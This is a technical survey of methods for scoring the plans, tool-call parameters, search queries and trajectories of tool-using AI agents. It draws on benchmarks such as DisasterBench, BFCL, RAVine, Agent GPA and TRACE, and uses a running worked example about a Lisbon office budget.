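Plan accuracy is the share of tasks with a correct plan, so it depends on the rule used to decide whether a plan is correct. The Lisbon plan, for example, is correct under any-order match on tool names but incorrect under exact match. Some planning scores, such as GPT-4's 88.9 on T-Eval, are averages of partial credit rather than percentages of correct plans.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterBench*, use one of the strictest rules. Their 233 tasks ask a model to plan a disaster-response analysis with 26 tools, many of them easy to confuse, such as one that detects objects in fog and another that detects them in low light. The model writes a plan without running anything. For each step, it gives a number, a tool, the inputs and outputs, and the earlier step it depends on. Four scores are each 1 or 0 for the whole plan:

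- **Tool accuracy** requires the right tool at every step, in the right position.
- **Parameter accuracy** also requires the right inputs and outputs at every step.
- **Dependency accuracy** requires the right tools and the right links between steps, but not the right parameters.
- **Exact match** requires everything.

The scorer first checks that the plan has the same number of steps as the reference. If it doesn't, all four scores are 0. Applied to the Lisbon question, the rules would give:

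| Plan | Tools | Parameters | Dependencies | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's four calls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same without the web search (A, C, B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same in reference order (A, B, C) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The reference plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A plan with one needless web search gets the same scores as a plan in which every tool is wrong. Removing that search doesn't help, because the two remaining searches are still in reverse order. The scores reflect the actual fault, the parameters, only after the needless search is removed and the other two are swapped.

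Chen, Yin and colleagues tested 14 models with five prompting methods. In the simplest, the model writes the plan directly. In the others, it reasons first or searches through several candidate plans.

| Model | Tool accuracy, direct | Exact match, direct | Exact match, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.97% | 68.24% | 73.39% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.82% | 66.52% | 66.52% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.23% | 58.37% | 62.23% |
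| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.24% | 57.94% | 61.80% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 64.38% | 57.51% | 66.52% |
| Qwen3-Max | 62.66% | 55.79% | 63.95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.09% | 54.08% | 65.67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.52% | 54.08% | 62.66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.65% | 45.92% | 65.67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.94% | 38.63% | 58.80% |
| Ministral-8B | 28.76% | 25.32% | 44.21% |
| Ministral-14B | 30.90% | 20.17% | 50.64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.03% | 15.88% | 28.33% |
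| Ministral-3B | 16.74% | 10.30% | 36.91% |

The difference between the first two columns is the share of plans with the right tools but a wrong parameter or link. It is largest for Llama-3.3-70B, at 22 points. That model planned about as well as GPT-5.4 when scored on tools alone, but much worse when parameters also counted.

The researchers also recorded the first mistake in every failed plan. Across all models and methods, it was a wrong tool in 48.8% of failures, a wrong parameter or link in 35.8%, and a structural problem such as a missing or extra step in the rest. Wrong links were almost never the first mistake, possibly because the scorer checks a step's inputs before its links, and an input that comes from an earlier step already names that step.

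The rule on length noticeably affects the results. Going by the published percentages, about 12% of the failed plans contained the whole reference plan, correct in every detail, followed by extra steps. In-order match would accept these plans, raising overall accuracy from about 48% to 54%. Some of the extra steps may be wasteful, but these plans are much closer to success than ones that start with the wrong tool.

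Chen, Yin and colleagues defend the fixed order by arguing that later steps use the outputs of earlier ones. This is true of a chain but not always of the 32 branching tasks. In one of their example plans, an image goes to both a forest detector and an urban detector, and either could run first. A dependency graph would allow both orders without loosening the checks on tools and parameters.

Strict scoring also penalizes small formatting mistakes heavily. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to reason step by step before writing its plan, exact match fell from 57.94% to 36.05%. Turning on a setting that enforces valid JSON raised it to 62.23%, so the model's reasoning did not cause the drop. The scorer recorded a parameter mistake as the first fault in 114 of the 233 plans, but only 12 plans had all the right tools and something else wrong. Most of the 114 must therefore have failed tool accuracy as well.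 A misnumbered step would be enough to cause both failures, since the scorer counts wrong step numbers as parameter mistakes.

### The effect of plan length

Whole-plan accuracy falls quickly as plans get longer. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 95% of steps right gets about 86% of three-step plans, 60% of ten-step plans and 36% of twenty-step plans right.

Scores from benchmarks with different plan lengths are hard to compare. An agent that gets 80% of two-step plans right succeeds on about 89% of steps (√0.80). One that gets 60% of ten-step plans right succeeds on about 95% of steps (0.60^(1/10)), so it is arguably the better planner despite its lower score. Reporting accuracy separately for each plan length avoids the problem.

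However, errors are often not independent. On DisasterBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost perfect on one-step plans but got only about 53% to 61% of four-step plans right, depending on the prompting method. If each step had an independent 98% chance of being right, the model would get 92% of four-step plans right. Later steps may be harder because they depend on earlier ones, and a longer plan gives the model more chances to add or leave out a step. The benchmark's plans average only 2.53 steps, so its results don't show whether accuracy keeps falling at the lengths common in web research.

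### How far a trajectory stays executable

A single pass-or-fail score for a long trajectory doesn't show where it went wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues' survey describes a step success rate, the share of a plan's steps that run successfully. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far an agent gets before its first failed call.

A prefix is the first k calls of a trajectory. It is executable if every call in it could run when the agent made it. The tool must exist, the parameters must fit its schema, any value the call refers to must already be available, and the environment must accept the call. A program checks this by replaying the calls or reading the recorded results, without a reference plan or an LLM judge.

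Let T be the number of calls in a trajectory and F the position of the first call that fails, with F = T + 1 if none does. The main measures are:

- **Trajectory executability rate:** the share of trajectories with no failed call.
- **Average executable share:** the average of (F − 1) / T, the part of each trajectory before its first failure.
- **Recovery rate:** among trajectories with a failed call, the share that still complete the task.

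For example, an agent has to remove someone from a contact list. It first tries to delete the contact using a phone number, but the tool requires an ID, so the call fails. The agent then searches for the contact to get the ID and deletes the entry. It has completed the task, but because the first call failed, F = 1 and its executable share is (1 − 1)/3 = 0. If only the third call had failed, the share would have been 2/3.

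Rezaeian and colleagues used 200 tasks each from BFCL v3, a function-calling benchmark, and ToolSandbox, where calls change the state of a simulated device. They added all 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, a customer-service test. Three models attempted each task with four agent designs, for 6,768 runs. The first design has no separate plan. The second writes a plan but doesn't have to follow it, the third gets its plan as an instruction, and the fourth has another model check the plan before the agent starts.

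For GPT-5.4, the table gives the share of runs with no failed call, followed by the share that completed the task:

| Agent design | BFCL v3 | ToolSandbox | τ³-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 69% / 61% | 74% / 59% | 95% / 43% |
| Optional plan | 78% / 78% | 82% / 61% | 94% / 46% |
| Plan as an instruction | 47% / 94% | 48% / 69% | 93% / 51% |
| Checked plan | 94% / 94% | 94% / 63% | 93% / 46% |

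On BFCL v3, agents with checked and unchecked plans completed the same share of tasks, but those with unchecked plans had a failed call in more than half of their runs. With Llama-4 Maverick, 190 of the 200 runs with an unchecked plan had a failed call, and 138 of those still succeeded. The other 10 runs all succeeded, for an overall success rate of 74%. So 93% of the successful runs included a failed call, which a test of the outcome alone would not reveal.

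A rejected search does little harm, but a failed call in the middle of a series of payments may leave only some of them completed. For payments, it would be reasonable to prefer the agent with fewer failed calls, even if both agents usually finish the task.

The τ³-bench column shows that a trajectory can be fully executable and still wrong. Without a separate plan, GPT-5.4 had no failed call in 95% of runs but completed only 43% of the tasks. The Lisbon agent would get a perfect executability score because all four of its calls ran without error, including the needless web search and the email search without an end date. Search tools accept almost any query, so executability is a weak test of planning for search agents and a better one for agents whose calls have strict requirements.

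Checking the plan first did not help on τ³-bench. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that users' replies and changes in the environment make advance plans outdated. In a separate experiment on the same tasks, a GPT-5.4 checker that could review up to five plans changed the trajectory executability rate by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 3.0. The checker added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes of model time per task.

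The researchers also plot the share of all runs that reach at least k calls without a failure. This curve falls when runs finish as well as when they fail, so a run that finishes correctly in three calls drops out at k = 4. With checked plans on BFCL v3, 94% of GPT-5.4's runs had no failed call, but the curve was down to 82% at the fourth call because at least 12% of the runs had finished without a failure by then. Their alternative curve, which at each k includes only the runs with at least k calls, is better for seeing where calls start to fail.

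## Scoring parameters and search queries

An agent can call the right tools in the right order and still ask them for the wrong things. An evaluator can check a call's parameters in four ways:

| Check | Question | A mistake it would catch in the Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Does the tool accept the call? | after = "springtime", where the tool requires a date |
| Names | Did the agent fill in the parameters the task needs? | No end date on the email search |
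| Values | Are the values right? | after = 1 March 2025 |
| Source | Did a value from an earlier result come from the right place? | from = Maya Chen's assistant, whose name is in the same directory entry |

### Checking calls without a reference

A program can check a call against the schema without a reference plan. *RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tests single calls in three stages. The tool must be on the list the model received, the call must include every required parameter and no undefined ones, and the user's request must support the values. In the last stage, a text or number value counts as an exact match only if it appears in the request. The program stops at the first stage the call fails.

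The experiment covered six small models and varied the number of available tools. On questions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the average pass rate was 62.6% with short tool lists and 9.1% with long ones.

A call can pass all three stages and still be wrong. When the researchers told the models only that a call had failed and let them try again, the pass rate across all their data rose from 43.8% to 58.6%. F1 against the reference calls rose much less, from 51.1% to 54.0%. A correct call can also fail. The Lisbon question doesn't contain the manager's name, so searching the question for it would find no support for the correct sender.

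Schema checks are even less useful for search tools. In *RAVine*, Xu, Long and colleagues (2025) gave six models a search tool and a tool for opening pages. The models made so few formatting and tool-choice errors that the results tables omit these errors.

### Matching by syntax tree

To check names and values, an evaluator needs a reference call and a rule for comparing the agent's call with it. A plain text comparison would reject a correct call that has different spacing or lists its named parameters in a different order. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, avoid this by comparing syntax trees, the structures that a parser extracts from code. The tree for a tool call has the tool's name at the top and each parameter with its value below. The method scales to thousands of tools because none of them has to run.

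Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the benchmark in a library of ready-made tests, includes a question about a loaded die that lands on six 60% of the time. The user wants the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call has n = 20, k = 5 and p = 0.6, and all three parameters are required. A strict tree matcher would treat other calls like this:

| Agent's parameters | Same text as the reference? | Same tree? |
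|---|---|---|
| k = 5, n = 20, p = 0.6 | No | Yes |
| n = 20, k = 5 | No | No, a required parameter is missing |
| n = 20, k = 5, p = "0.6" | No | No, the value is text instead of a number |
| n = 20, k = 5, p = 0.4 | No | No, the value is wrong |

The matching rules vary. According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), lists must match in order, and every call must be right if a task needs several. The rule on lists makes sense for stops on a route but not for recipients of an email. *UniACE* (2026) has an LLM judge apply BFCL's rules and allows some conversion between text and numbers, so the judge might accept the third call in the table. *Notation Matters* (2026) prefers the original matcher because a program avoids the cost and variability of an LLM judge.

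Whether the matcher compares values at all matters more. *APIGen* (2024) describes BFCL's tree check as covering tool names, required parameters and data types. The call with p = 0.4 would pass this check. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) reports exact matches separately from valid JSON output.

The comparison rule can change a parameter score considerably, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing the rule. *Context Tuning for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Anantha, Bethi and colleagues, 2023) tested a planner for a digital assistant with 59 tools. Its plans were 85.24% accurate by tree matching and 67.33% by exact match. The gap was just as large when the researchers supplied the correct tools and context (91.47% and 72.65%), so poor tool retrieval doesn't explain it.

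### Scoring the Lisbon parameters

The Lisbon reference plan has seven parameters: one for the directory, four for the email search and two for the document search.

| Parameter | Reference | Agent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_people: name | Maya Chen | Maya Chen | Exact |
| search_email: query | Lisbon office budget | Lisbon office budget | Exact |
| search_email: from | The manager | The manager | Exact |
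| search_email: after | 1 March 2026 | 1 March 2026 | Exact |
| search_email: before | 1 April 2026 | – | Missing |
| search_docs: query | Lisbon office budget | Lisbon budget 2026 | Only if the evaluator accepts the rewording |
| search_docs: author | The manager | The manager | Exact |

Five of the seven parameters match exactly, so parameter correctness is 5/7 ≈ 71%. It rises to 6/7 ≈ 86% if the two document queries count as equivalent. The agent's score for whole calls is 1/3 under the exact rule, because only the directory lookup is entirely right, and 2/3 if the rewording is acceptable.

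Parameter F1 also penalizes parameters the agent shouldn't have filled in. The agent filled in seven parameters too, counting the query in its unnecessary web search.

| What has to match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parameter's name | 6/7 | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| Its name and exact value | 5/7 | 5/7 | 0.71 |
| Its name and an equivalent value | 6/7 | 6/7 | 0.86 |

The web search has already lowered the agent's precision on tool names, so this F1 penalizes the agent a second time for the same call. An evaluator who reports both scores could avoid this by computing parameter F1 only on calls that match a reference call. F1 on parameter names would then be 12/13 ≈ 0.92, because the only error would be the missing end date.

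### The choice of denominator

The denominator matters even more when an agent skips calls. Compare the Lisbon agent with one that looks up Maya Chen in the directory and then stops, using exact matches:

| Denominator | Lisbon agent | Agent that stops after the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters in the reference plan | 5/7 = 71% | 1/7 = 14% |
| Reference parameters of the tools the agent called | 5/7 = 71% | 1/1 = 100% |
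| Parameters the agent filled in for those tools | 5/6 = 83% | 1/1 = 100% |

Only the first denominator ranks the agents sensibly. The second leaves out skipped calls, and the third also leaves out missing parameters. If the evaluator accepts the reworded query, the third denominator gives the Lisbon agent 6/6 despite its missing end date.

*TRAJECT-Bench* has a "usage" score that compares an agent's parameters with the reference, but only for tools the agent chose correctly. In one test with indirectly worded requests, Claude 4 could choose only from tools that a retriever had picked. It included 39.7% of the reference tools and chose exactly the right set 3.1% of the time, yet its usage score was 67.2%. If the score covered every reference tool, it could not exceed 39.7%, and a rough estimate would be 27% (39.7% × 67.2%).

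A November 2026 paper on agent memory, *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), replaces this score with a funnel. It uses TRAJECT-Bench's indirectly worded tasks but hides the tools behind a search function, so the agent has to find a tool before calling it. The main measures are:

- **Discovery recall:** the share of reference tools the agent found.
- **Selection recall:** the share of reference tools it called.
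- **Usage recall:** the share of reference calls it made with the right parameters.
- **Usage precision:** the share of its task-related calls that match a reference call.

In the Lisbon example, if the reworded query is accepted, the original agent has a selection recall of 3/3 and a usage recall of 2/3. The agent that stops early gets 1/3 on both, but its usage precision is 1/1, compared with 2/4 for the original agent.

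The study gave GPT-5.5 written lessons from its earlier successes, its earlier failures, both or neither. Each row covers 720 tasks:

| Memory | Discovery recall | Selection recall | Usage recall | Usage precision | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 50.5% | 68.1% |
| Failures | 81.0% | 73.9% | 71.9% | 49.0% | 71.0% |
| Successes | 78.7% | 72.2% | 70.5% | 56.2% | 72.2% |
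| Both | 81.1% | 74.5% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 73.2% |

Without memory, the agent missed 34% of the reference calls, mostly calls to tools it never found. In one task, it needed a fact about the number 42, some learning resources on diversity and an example of the word "excellent". It made one broad search for tools, found only a dictionary, and invented links to the learning resources. With both kinds of memory, it searched separately for each part and found all three tools.

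Dividing usage recall by selection recall approximates the old score and gives about 97% in every row. The old score would therefore have shown almost none of the improvement from memory, which raised usage recall by 6.4 points.

That 97% also overstates how well the agent filled in parameters. When the agent got a required parameter wrong, the tool returned an error and the agent could try again. Usage recall counts the eventual success, while failed attempts lower only usage precision, which was around 50%. To measure how well an agent fills in parameters the first time, an evaluator would have to score first attempts separately.

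### Values from earlier results

The Lisbon agent has to copy the manager's name from the directory into two later searches. For sequential tasks, *TRAJECT-Bench* specifies which output of one tool supplies which parameter of the next. A program can use such a link to compare the value in the later call with the value the earlier tool returned.

Some evaluations avoid this check. *CallNavi* uses placeholders for values that depend on earlier steps and for text with no single right answer. In the Lisbon plan, that would exclude both queries and both uses of the manager's name, leaving three of the seven parameters to score. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test of voice agents, has its LLM judge accept any real value that could plausibly have come from an earlier call. The judge would catch a made-up flight number but not the real number of the wrong flight.

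A judge that can't see the earlier result may make the opposite mistake. In an example from *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), all four judges rejected a vehicle ID that the agent had correctly copied from an earlier tool result they couldn't see. When the researchers hid the source of a correct value and left a wrong value visible, no judge did better than chance at telling right values from wrong ones. Larger judges had the same problem. Showing judges the full history helped with copied values, but not with values that appear nowhere in the history, such as those the agent inferred. A program is a safer choice than a judge if it can follow the link between two calls.

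*RAVine* has a simple check on where web addresses come from. An agent is supposed to open pages that its searches returned, but any text formatted as an address fits the schema. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, 36.8% of attempts to open a page failed because of a bad address, probably because the model invented or miscopied it. The rate was 58.2% with a longer context window.

An agent that learned the manager's name in training can fill in the "from" parameter correctly before the directory responds. An evaluator can detect this by changing the name in the directory and running the task again. If the later searches still use the old name, the agent wasn't relying on the directory.

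### Dates, senders and other filters

Filters usually have exact values, so a program can check them without an LLM judge. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against manipulative users, requires exact equality for structured fields wherever possible and uses an LLM judge only for free text. This split seems right for search calls too.

The program should first convert values to a standard form, so that "1 March 2026" equals "2026-03-01" and a person's full name and email address match the same staff record. Looser rules are risky for filters. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* tells its judge to treat "August 20" and "2026-08-20" as equal and to accept numbers within 5%. The first rule ignores the year. The second, if applied literally to years, would accept anything from 1925 to 2127 in place of 2026.

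Comparing the days that date ranges cover is more informative than comparing their endpoints. Suppose the employee asks the Lisbon question on 30 June 2026. The agent's email search has no end date, so it covers 122 days, including all 31 days of March. Its recall over days is 31/31 and its precision is 31/122 ≈ 25%. An agent that searched only the first week of March would have a precision of 7/7 and a recall of 7/31 ≈ 23%, and it would miss the approval on 12 March. Searching too narrow a range is usually worse, because a good retriever can still rank the right email first in a range that is too wide, but it can't return an email that the filter has excluded.

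An agent can be right to leave out a filter. If the question asked for approvals since 1 March, leaving "before" empty would be correct, because the default range runs to the present. Agents can also put a restriction in the query text. The document search has no date parameter, so adding "2026" to the query was a reasonable way to narrow the results. This query may have been better than the reference query, which is another reason not to require the same words.

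### Comparing the wording of queries

Queries are the hardest parameters to score because a correct query can be worded in many ways. An evaluator can compare two queries by their text, by their similarity in meaning, or with an LLM judge.

String matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but it rejects harmless changes. Counting shared words is more forgiving, but it doesn't account for which words matter. "Lisbon budget 2026" and "Lisbon office party" each share two of their three words with "Lisbon office budget", though only the first is about a budget.

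Embedding similarity, which M³-Bench uses to pair calls, can match phrases with similar meanings, such as "spending plan" and "budget". But it can also miss small changes that matter, since "Lisbon office budget 2025" and "Lisbon office budget 2026" would probably have very similar vectors. The evaluator also has to choose a similarity threshold, and one that works for office budgets may not work for medical questions.

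**An LLM judge** can consider the user's request. *PluginEval* (2026) gives its judge the request, the agent's calls and a human-verified reference. The judge may use the request to decide whether two values are equivalent, but not to add requirements or to accept a call just because it looks plausible. These rules make judgments more consistent, but the agent still loses credit if its query is better than the reference.

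*TACT-Bench* compared its judge with two people on 100 pairs of free-text values, half of which the judge had called equivalent. The people agreed with the judge 91% of the time on average, and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.82. This is a good result, but it may not apply to search queries. The texts were descriptions, such as the reason for a support ticket, which are interchangeable if they record the same facts. Search queries with the same meaning can still return different documents.

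*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) uses a judge prompt that covers, among other things, whether two calls would produce the same result for the user. That is the right criterion for search queries, but the judge has to guess whether they meet it because it isn't given the search results. For example, if the Lisbon office's budget document never mentions the year, it might rank much lower for "Lisbon budget 2026" than for "Lisbon office budget".

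### Running the query

An evaluator can test a search query by running it on a fixed retriever and checking whether the results include the documents the task needs. *RAVine* does this with 84 questions from Bing's search logs and a collection of nearly 11 million web pages. Human annotators had already marked relevant passages for each question.

Let Dₜ be the set of pages returned by search t, R the set of relevant pages and T the number of searches. The coverage after t searches is the share of relevant pages that have appeared so far:

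C(t) = |(D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₜ) ∩ R| / |R|

The scores follow from this:

search gain of search t = C(t) − C(t − 1)

search recall = C(T)

search precision = (|D₁ ∩ R| + … + |D_T ∩ R|) / (|D₁| + … + |D_T|)

Suppose four documents are relevant to the Lisbon question, and an agent makes three searches that return five results each. The third search repeats the first.

| Search | Relevant results | New relevant results | Coverage | Gain |
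|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |

Search recall is 0.75 and search precision is 6/15 = 0.40. The wasted third search left precision unchanged, because precision counts repeated results again, but it lowered the average gain from 0.375 to 0.25. Xu and colleagues weight all searches equally, so the average gain on a question is C(T) / T, or recall divided by the number of searches. It is a useful measure of efficiency, but it adds no information beyond those two numbers.

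Here are some of their results with a retriever that compares meanings:

| Model | Context window | Turns | Search precision | Search recall | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32k tokens | 4.0 | 21.1% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 32k tokens | 2.8 | 19.2% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32k tokens | 2.7 | 12.1% | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 32k tokens | 9.3 | 19.3% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
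| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 128k tokens | 113.3 | 8.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% |

With the longer context window, Qwen3-8B took about 12 times as many turns on average but found hardly any more of the relevant pages. A few very long runs probably account for the high average, since the gain would be much lower if every run had been that long. The query text alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because each query could look sensible by itself.

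Xu and colleagues conclude from the low recall that the models explore poorly, but recall may also be low because the questions are broad, and some may have far more relevant pages than a few searches could return. A model can also write a good answer after finding only some of the relevant pages. Search precision correlated only weakly with the completeness of the final reports, partly because the models often relied on information learned in training.

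### The retriever's effect on query scores

Running the queries makes the score depend on the retriever again, because the retriever determines which pages are in Dₜ. Xu and colleagues repeated their tests with BM25, a retriever that matches words, and found that the models performed inconsistently between the two retrievers.

In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent called DR Tulu questions that each describe one scientific paper, and checked whether its output included that paper. With ten results per search, the agent succeeded on 81.2% of questions with BM25, compared with 63.0% with gte-Qwen and 49.3% with ReasonIR, two retrievers built on language models. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to DR Tulu's queries, which were often strings of keywords and therefore suited BM25.

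gte-Qwen did slightly better than BM25 on the open-ended questions in the same benchmark, and BM25 was the weaker retriever for every agent on BrowseComp-Plus. Any fixed retriever therefore favors some styles of query.

An evaluator could reduce this bias by recording each agent's queries and running them on several retrievers afterward. A query that finds the needed document with most of them is probably good, while one that works with only one may just suit that retriever. This takes little work, but it can't fully remove the original retriever's influence, because the agent wrote its later queries after reading that retriever's results.

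Another option is to replace the retriever with a set of rules. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,608 questions about invented future events, each broken down into the facts needed to answer it. A language model simulates the search engine. If a query asks for one of the facts, at least one of the four results contains it. If the query combines several requests, all four results are noise. The paper measures hit rate, the share of queries that match a fact, and fact coverage, the share of facts the agent found.

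These scores don't depend on how a real retriever ranks pages, but they do depend on the simulated engine's rules. Qwen3-32B had a hit rate of 23.8% with only basic instructions. When the prompt explained how to write queries the engine would accept, the hit rate rose to 42.6%, and fact coverage rose from 12.3% to 24.0%. Some of this gain may come from better planning, since the prompt also included examples of breaking down a question. But this engine would return only noise for a query about the budgets of the Lisbon and Porto offices, while a real search tool might return a document that lists both.

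## Scoring a trajectory without a reference plan

For open-ended search, nobody can list every acceptable plan, so evaluators often ask a language model to grade the agent's calls without a reference. The model can accept plans that no one anticipated. But its grades can be wrong, and if it sees how the run ended, it may grade the answer instead of the plan.

### Grading a plan from the question and the tools

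In the simplest setup, the judge receives the user's question, the tool definitions and the agent's calls, and must work out what the question requires. For the Lisbon agent, a good judge would find both real faults, the needless web search and the missing end date, without penalizing the reworded query or the order of the searches. It could also accept an agent that found the manager in an organization chart.

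However, the judge has no more information about the tools than the agent had, so a poor tool description can lead both to make errors. The judge can still only estimate how well a query would work.

### Agent GPA's separate judges

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate judge to score each aspect of a run from 0 to 3. GPA stands for goal, plan and action.

| Judge | What it checks | The Lisbon agent |
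|---|---|---|
| Goal fulfillment | Whether the agent met the user's goal | Depends on the mail index |
| Plan quality | Whether the plan suits the goal and the available tools | Includes a needless web search |
| Tool selection | Whether each step uses the right tool | Uses web search for an internal matter |
| Plan adherence | Whether the agent did what it had planned | Full marks if it planned these four calls |
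| Tool calling | Whether the parameters are right and the agent read the results correctly | Leaves out the end date |
| Logical consistency | Whether each step follows from earlier information and instructions | No fault in the calls |
| Execution efficiency | Whether the agent wasted steps | One wasted search |

Jia and colleagues leave out the quality of the tools, such as the relevance of search results, because the agent doesn't control it. The tool-calling judge still mixes planning with reading, so an evaluator who only wants to score planning should split it in two. The plan quality judge needs an explicit plan, so the researchers didn't use it for two of their three sets of runs, where the agents' records contained none.

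The judges were tested on runs of a web research agent in which experts had labeled the errors. The six judges other than the goal fulfillment judge together caught 267 of the 281 errors in the test set (95%) and identified the right step for 241 of them. A single general judge caught at most 154. Six judges have six chances to mention each error, so some of this gain would appear even if none of them were better than the general judge.

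The individual results vary more. In the table, "same grade" means the judge and a person agreed on whether a run deserved the lowest score, the highest or something in between. The last column is Krippendorff's alpha between repeated scorings by the same judge, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Labeled errors | Errors caught | Same grade as a person | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
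| Plan quality | 14 | 71.4% | 69.5% | 0.63 |
| Tool selection | 104 | 97.1% | 86.8% | 0.91 |
| Plan adherence | 65 | 89.2% | 86.4% | 0.83 |
| Tool calling | 128 | 96.9% | 72.5% | 0.88 |
| Logical consistency | 140 | 82.9% | 88.1% | 0.73 |
| Execution efficiency | 119 | 93.3% | 35.6% | 0.93 |

The plan-quality judge missed the largest share of errors and was the least consistent. It had only 14 errors to find, so its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The efficiency judge was the most consistent but matched the person's grade in barely a third of runs, so consistent scores are not necessarily correct. Jia and colleagues suspect that it lowers scores for errors unrelated to efficiency.

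The paper's precision figures match a count over only the 281 labeled errors. For example, the plan quality judge caught 10 of the 14 errors assigned to it and flagged 17 assigned only to other judges, which gives the published precision of 10/27 = 37%. The figures therefore don't measure false alarms in the usual sense, where a judge flags a step that has nothing wrong with it.

The catch rates also depend on who checks the judges' output. Three people decided whether each judge had identified each error. When a language model made these decisions instead, the share of tool-calling errors counted as caught with the same prompts fell from 96.9% to 78.6%.

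### When the judge has seen the answer

The judge receives the whole trajectory, including the final answer, but the plan quality prompt tells it to consider only the tools and information available when the agent wrote the plan. The prompt calls it "an immediate failure" if the judge mentions the agent's actions, the tools' outputs or the final answer. The one exception is a revised plan, where the judge has to read the results that led to the revision.

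The Lisbon agent made the same four calls whether or not the mail index contained the June email, so its plan deserves the same grade in both cases. But a judge that sees the final answer has an obvious reason to treat the missing end date as a serious fault when the agent answers with the June figure, while the same omission looks harmless when the agent answers €240,000.

Knowing an outcome also biases people's judgments. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research going back to 1975 in which people who knew an outcome overestimated how likely it had been, and a comparison of clinical timelines in which language models showed a similar shift. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a related bias in LLM judges called "fallacy oversight", where the judge ignores faulty reasoning and considers only whether the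 final result is right.

Telling the judge to ignore the final answer may not be enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied judges that had seen an earlier score for the same text. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the earlier score's influence on the one combination of model and task where the paper tried them. This is indirect evidence, since an earlier score isn't the same as a final answer.

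In *AgentVidBench* (2026), all three judges gave much higher trajectory scores to runs with correct answers, although none of the judges had the answer key. This could mean that good searches lead to correct answers, or that the judges recognized correct answers and scored those trajectories higher because of them.

Agent GPA has some weak evidence in its favor. Its plan quality judge rarely flagged the same problems as the five judges it was compared with (Cohen's kappa was between −0.06 and 0.09), so it wasn't just measuring execution again. But the comparison leaves out the goal fulfillment judge, so the final answer may still have affected the plan scores.

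*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested an extreme case in which the judge saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs, including four types that left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often because its input was identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these four types and flagged none of 100 fault-free runs.

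The safest approach is to withhold the outcome from the judge. In *Counsel* (2026), the judge grades each step using only the information the agent had at that point. For a written plan, this means giving the judge only the question, the tool definitions and the plan.

### TRACE

*Beyond the Final Answer* introduces a method called TRACE, which scores a trajectory for efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity. After each call, a program adds the tool, its input and its output to an "evidence bank". If the mail index holds only the March email, the Lisbon agent's bank looks like this:

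| Entry | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_people | The manager's name |
| 2 | web_search | Nothing relevant |
| 3 | search_docs | A draft without an approved figure |
| 4 | search_email | The approval of €240,000 |

**Efficiency.** Once the agent has answered correctly, an LLM judge picks the smallest set of entries that supports the answer. Here that is entries 1 and 4. The score is the share of entries in this set:

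efficiency = necessary entries / all entries = 2/4 = 0.50

The reference plan would score only 2/3, because its document search also turned out to be unnecessary. A careful assistant couldn't have known that in advance, so the score partly depends on luck.

To measure **hallucination**, the judge checks at each step whether the agent's written reasoning follows from the entries collected so far. If the agent named Maya Chen's manager before looking in the directory, that step would count as a hallucination even if the name was right. This makes the measure useful for detecting reliance on prior knowledge, but "unsupported reasoning" would be a better name for it.

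To score **adaptivity**, the judge checks whether the agent acknowledges a tool failure and tries a sensible alternative. If the mail server timed out, for example, an adaptive agent might search the documents rather than keep retrying the email search. The judge needs some discretion, because one retry after a timeout is often reasonable.

To test TRACE, the researchers took reference trajectories from GTA, a benchmark for general tool agents, and rearranged their calls into other valid orders. They then inserted unnecessary steps, unsupported reasoning and responses to failed tools, and labeled every step. With the evidence bank, GPT-4.1's accuracy at identifying unnecessary steps rose from 81.5% to 94.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 76.6% to 90.0%. Accuracy at identifying hallucination rose by at most 7 points. On a second dataset without written reasoning, only the smallest of the five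 judges gained more than 2 points.

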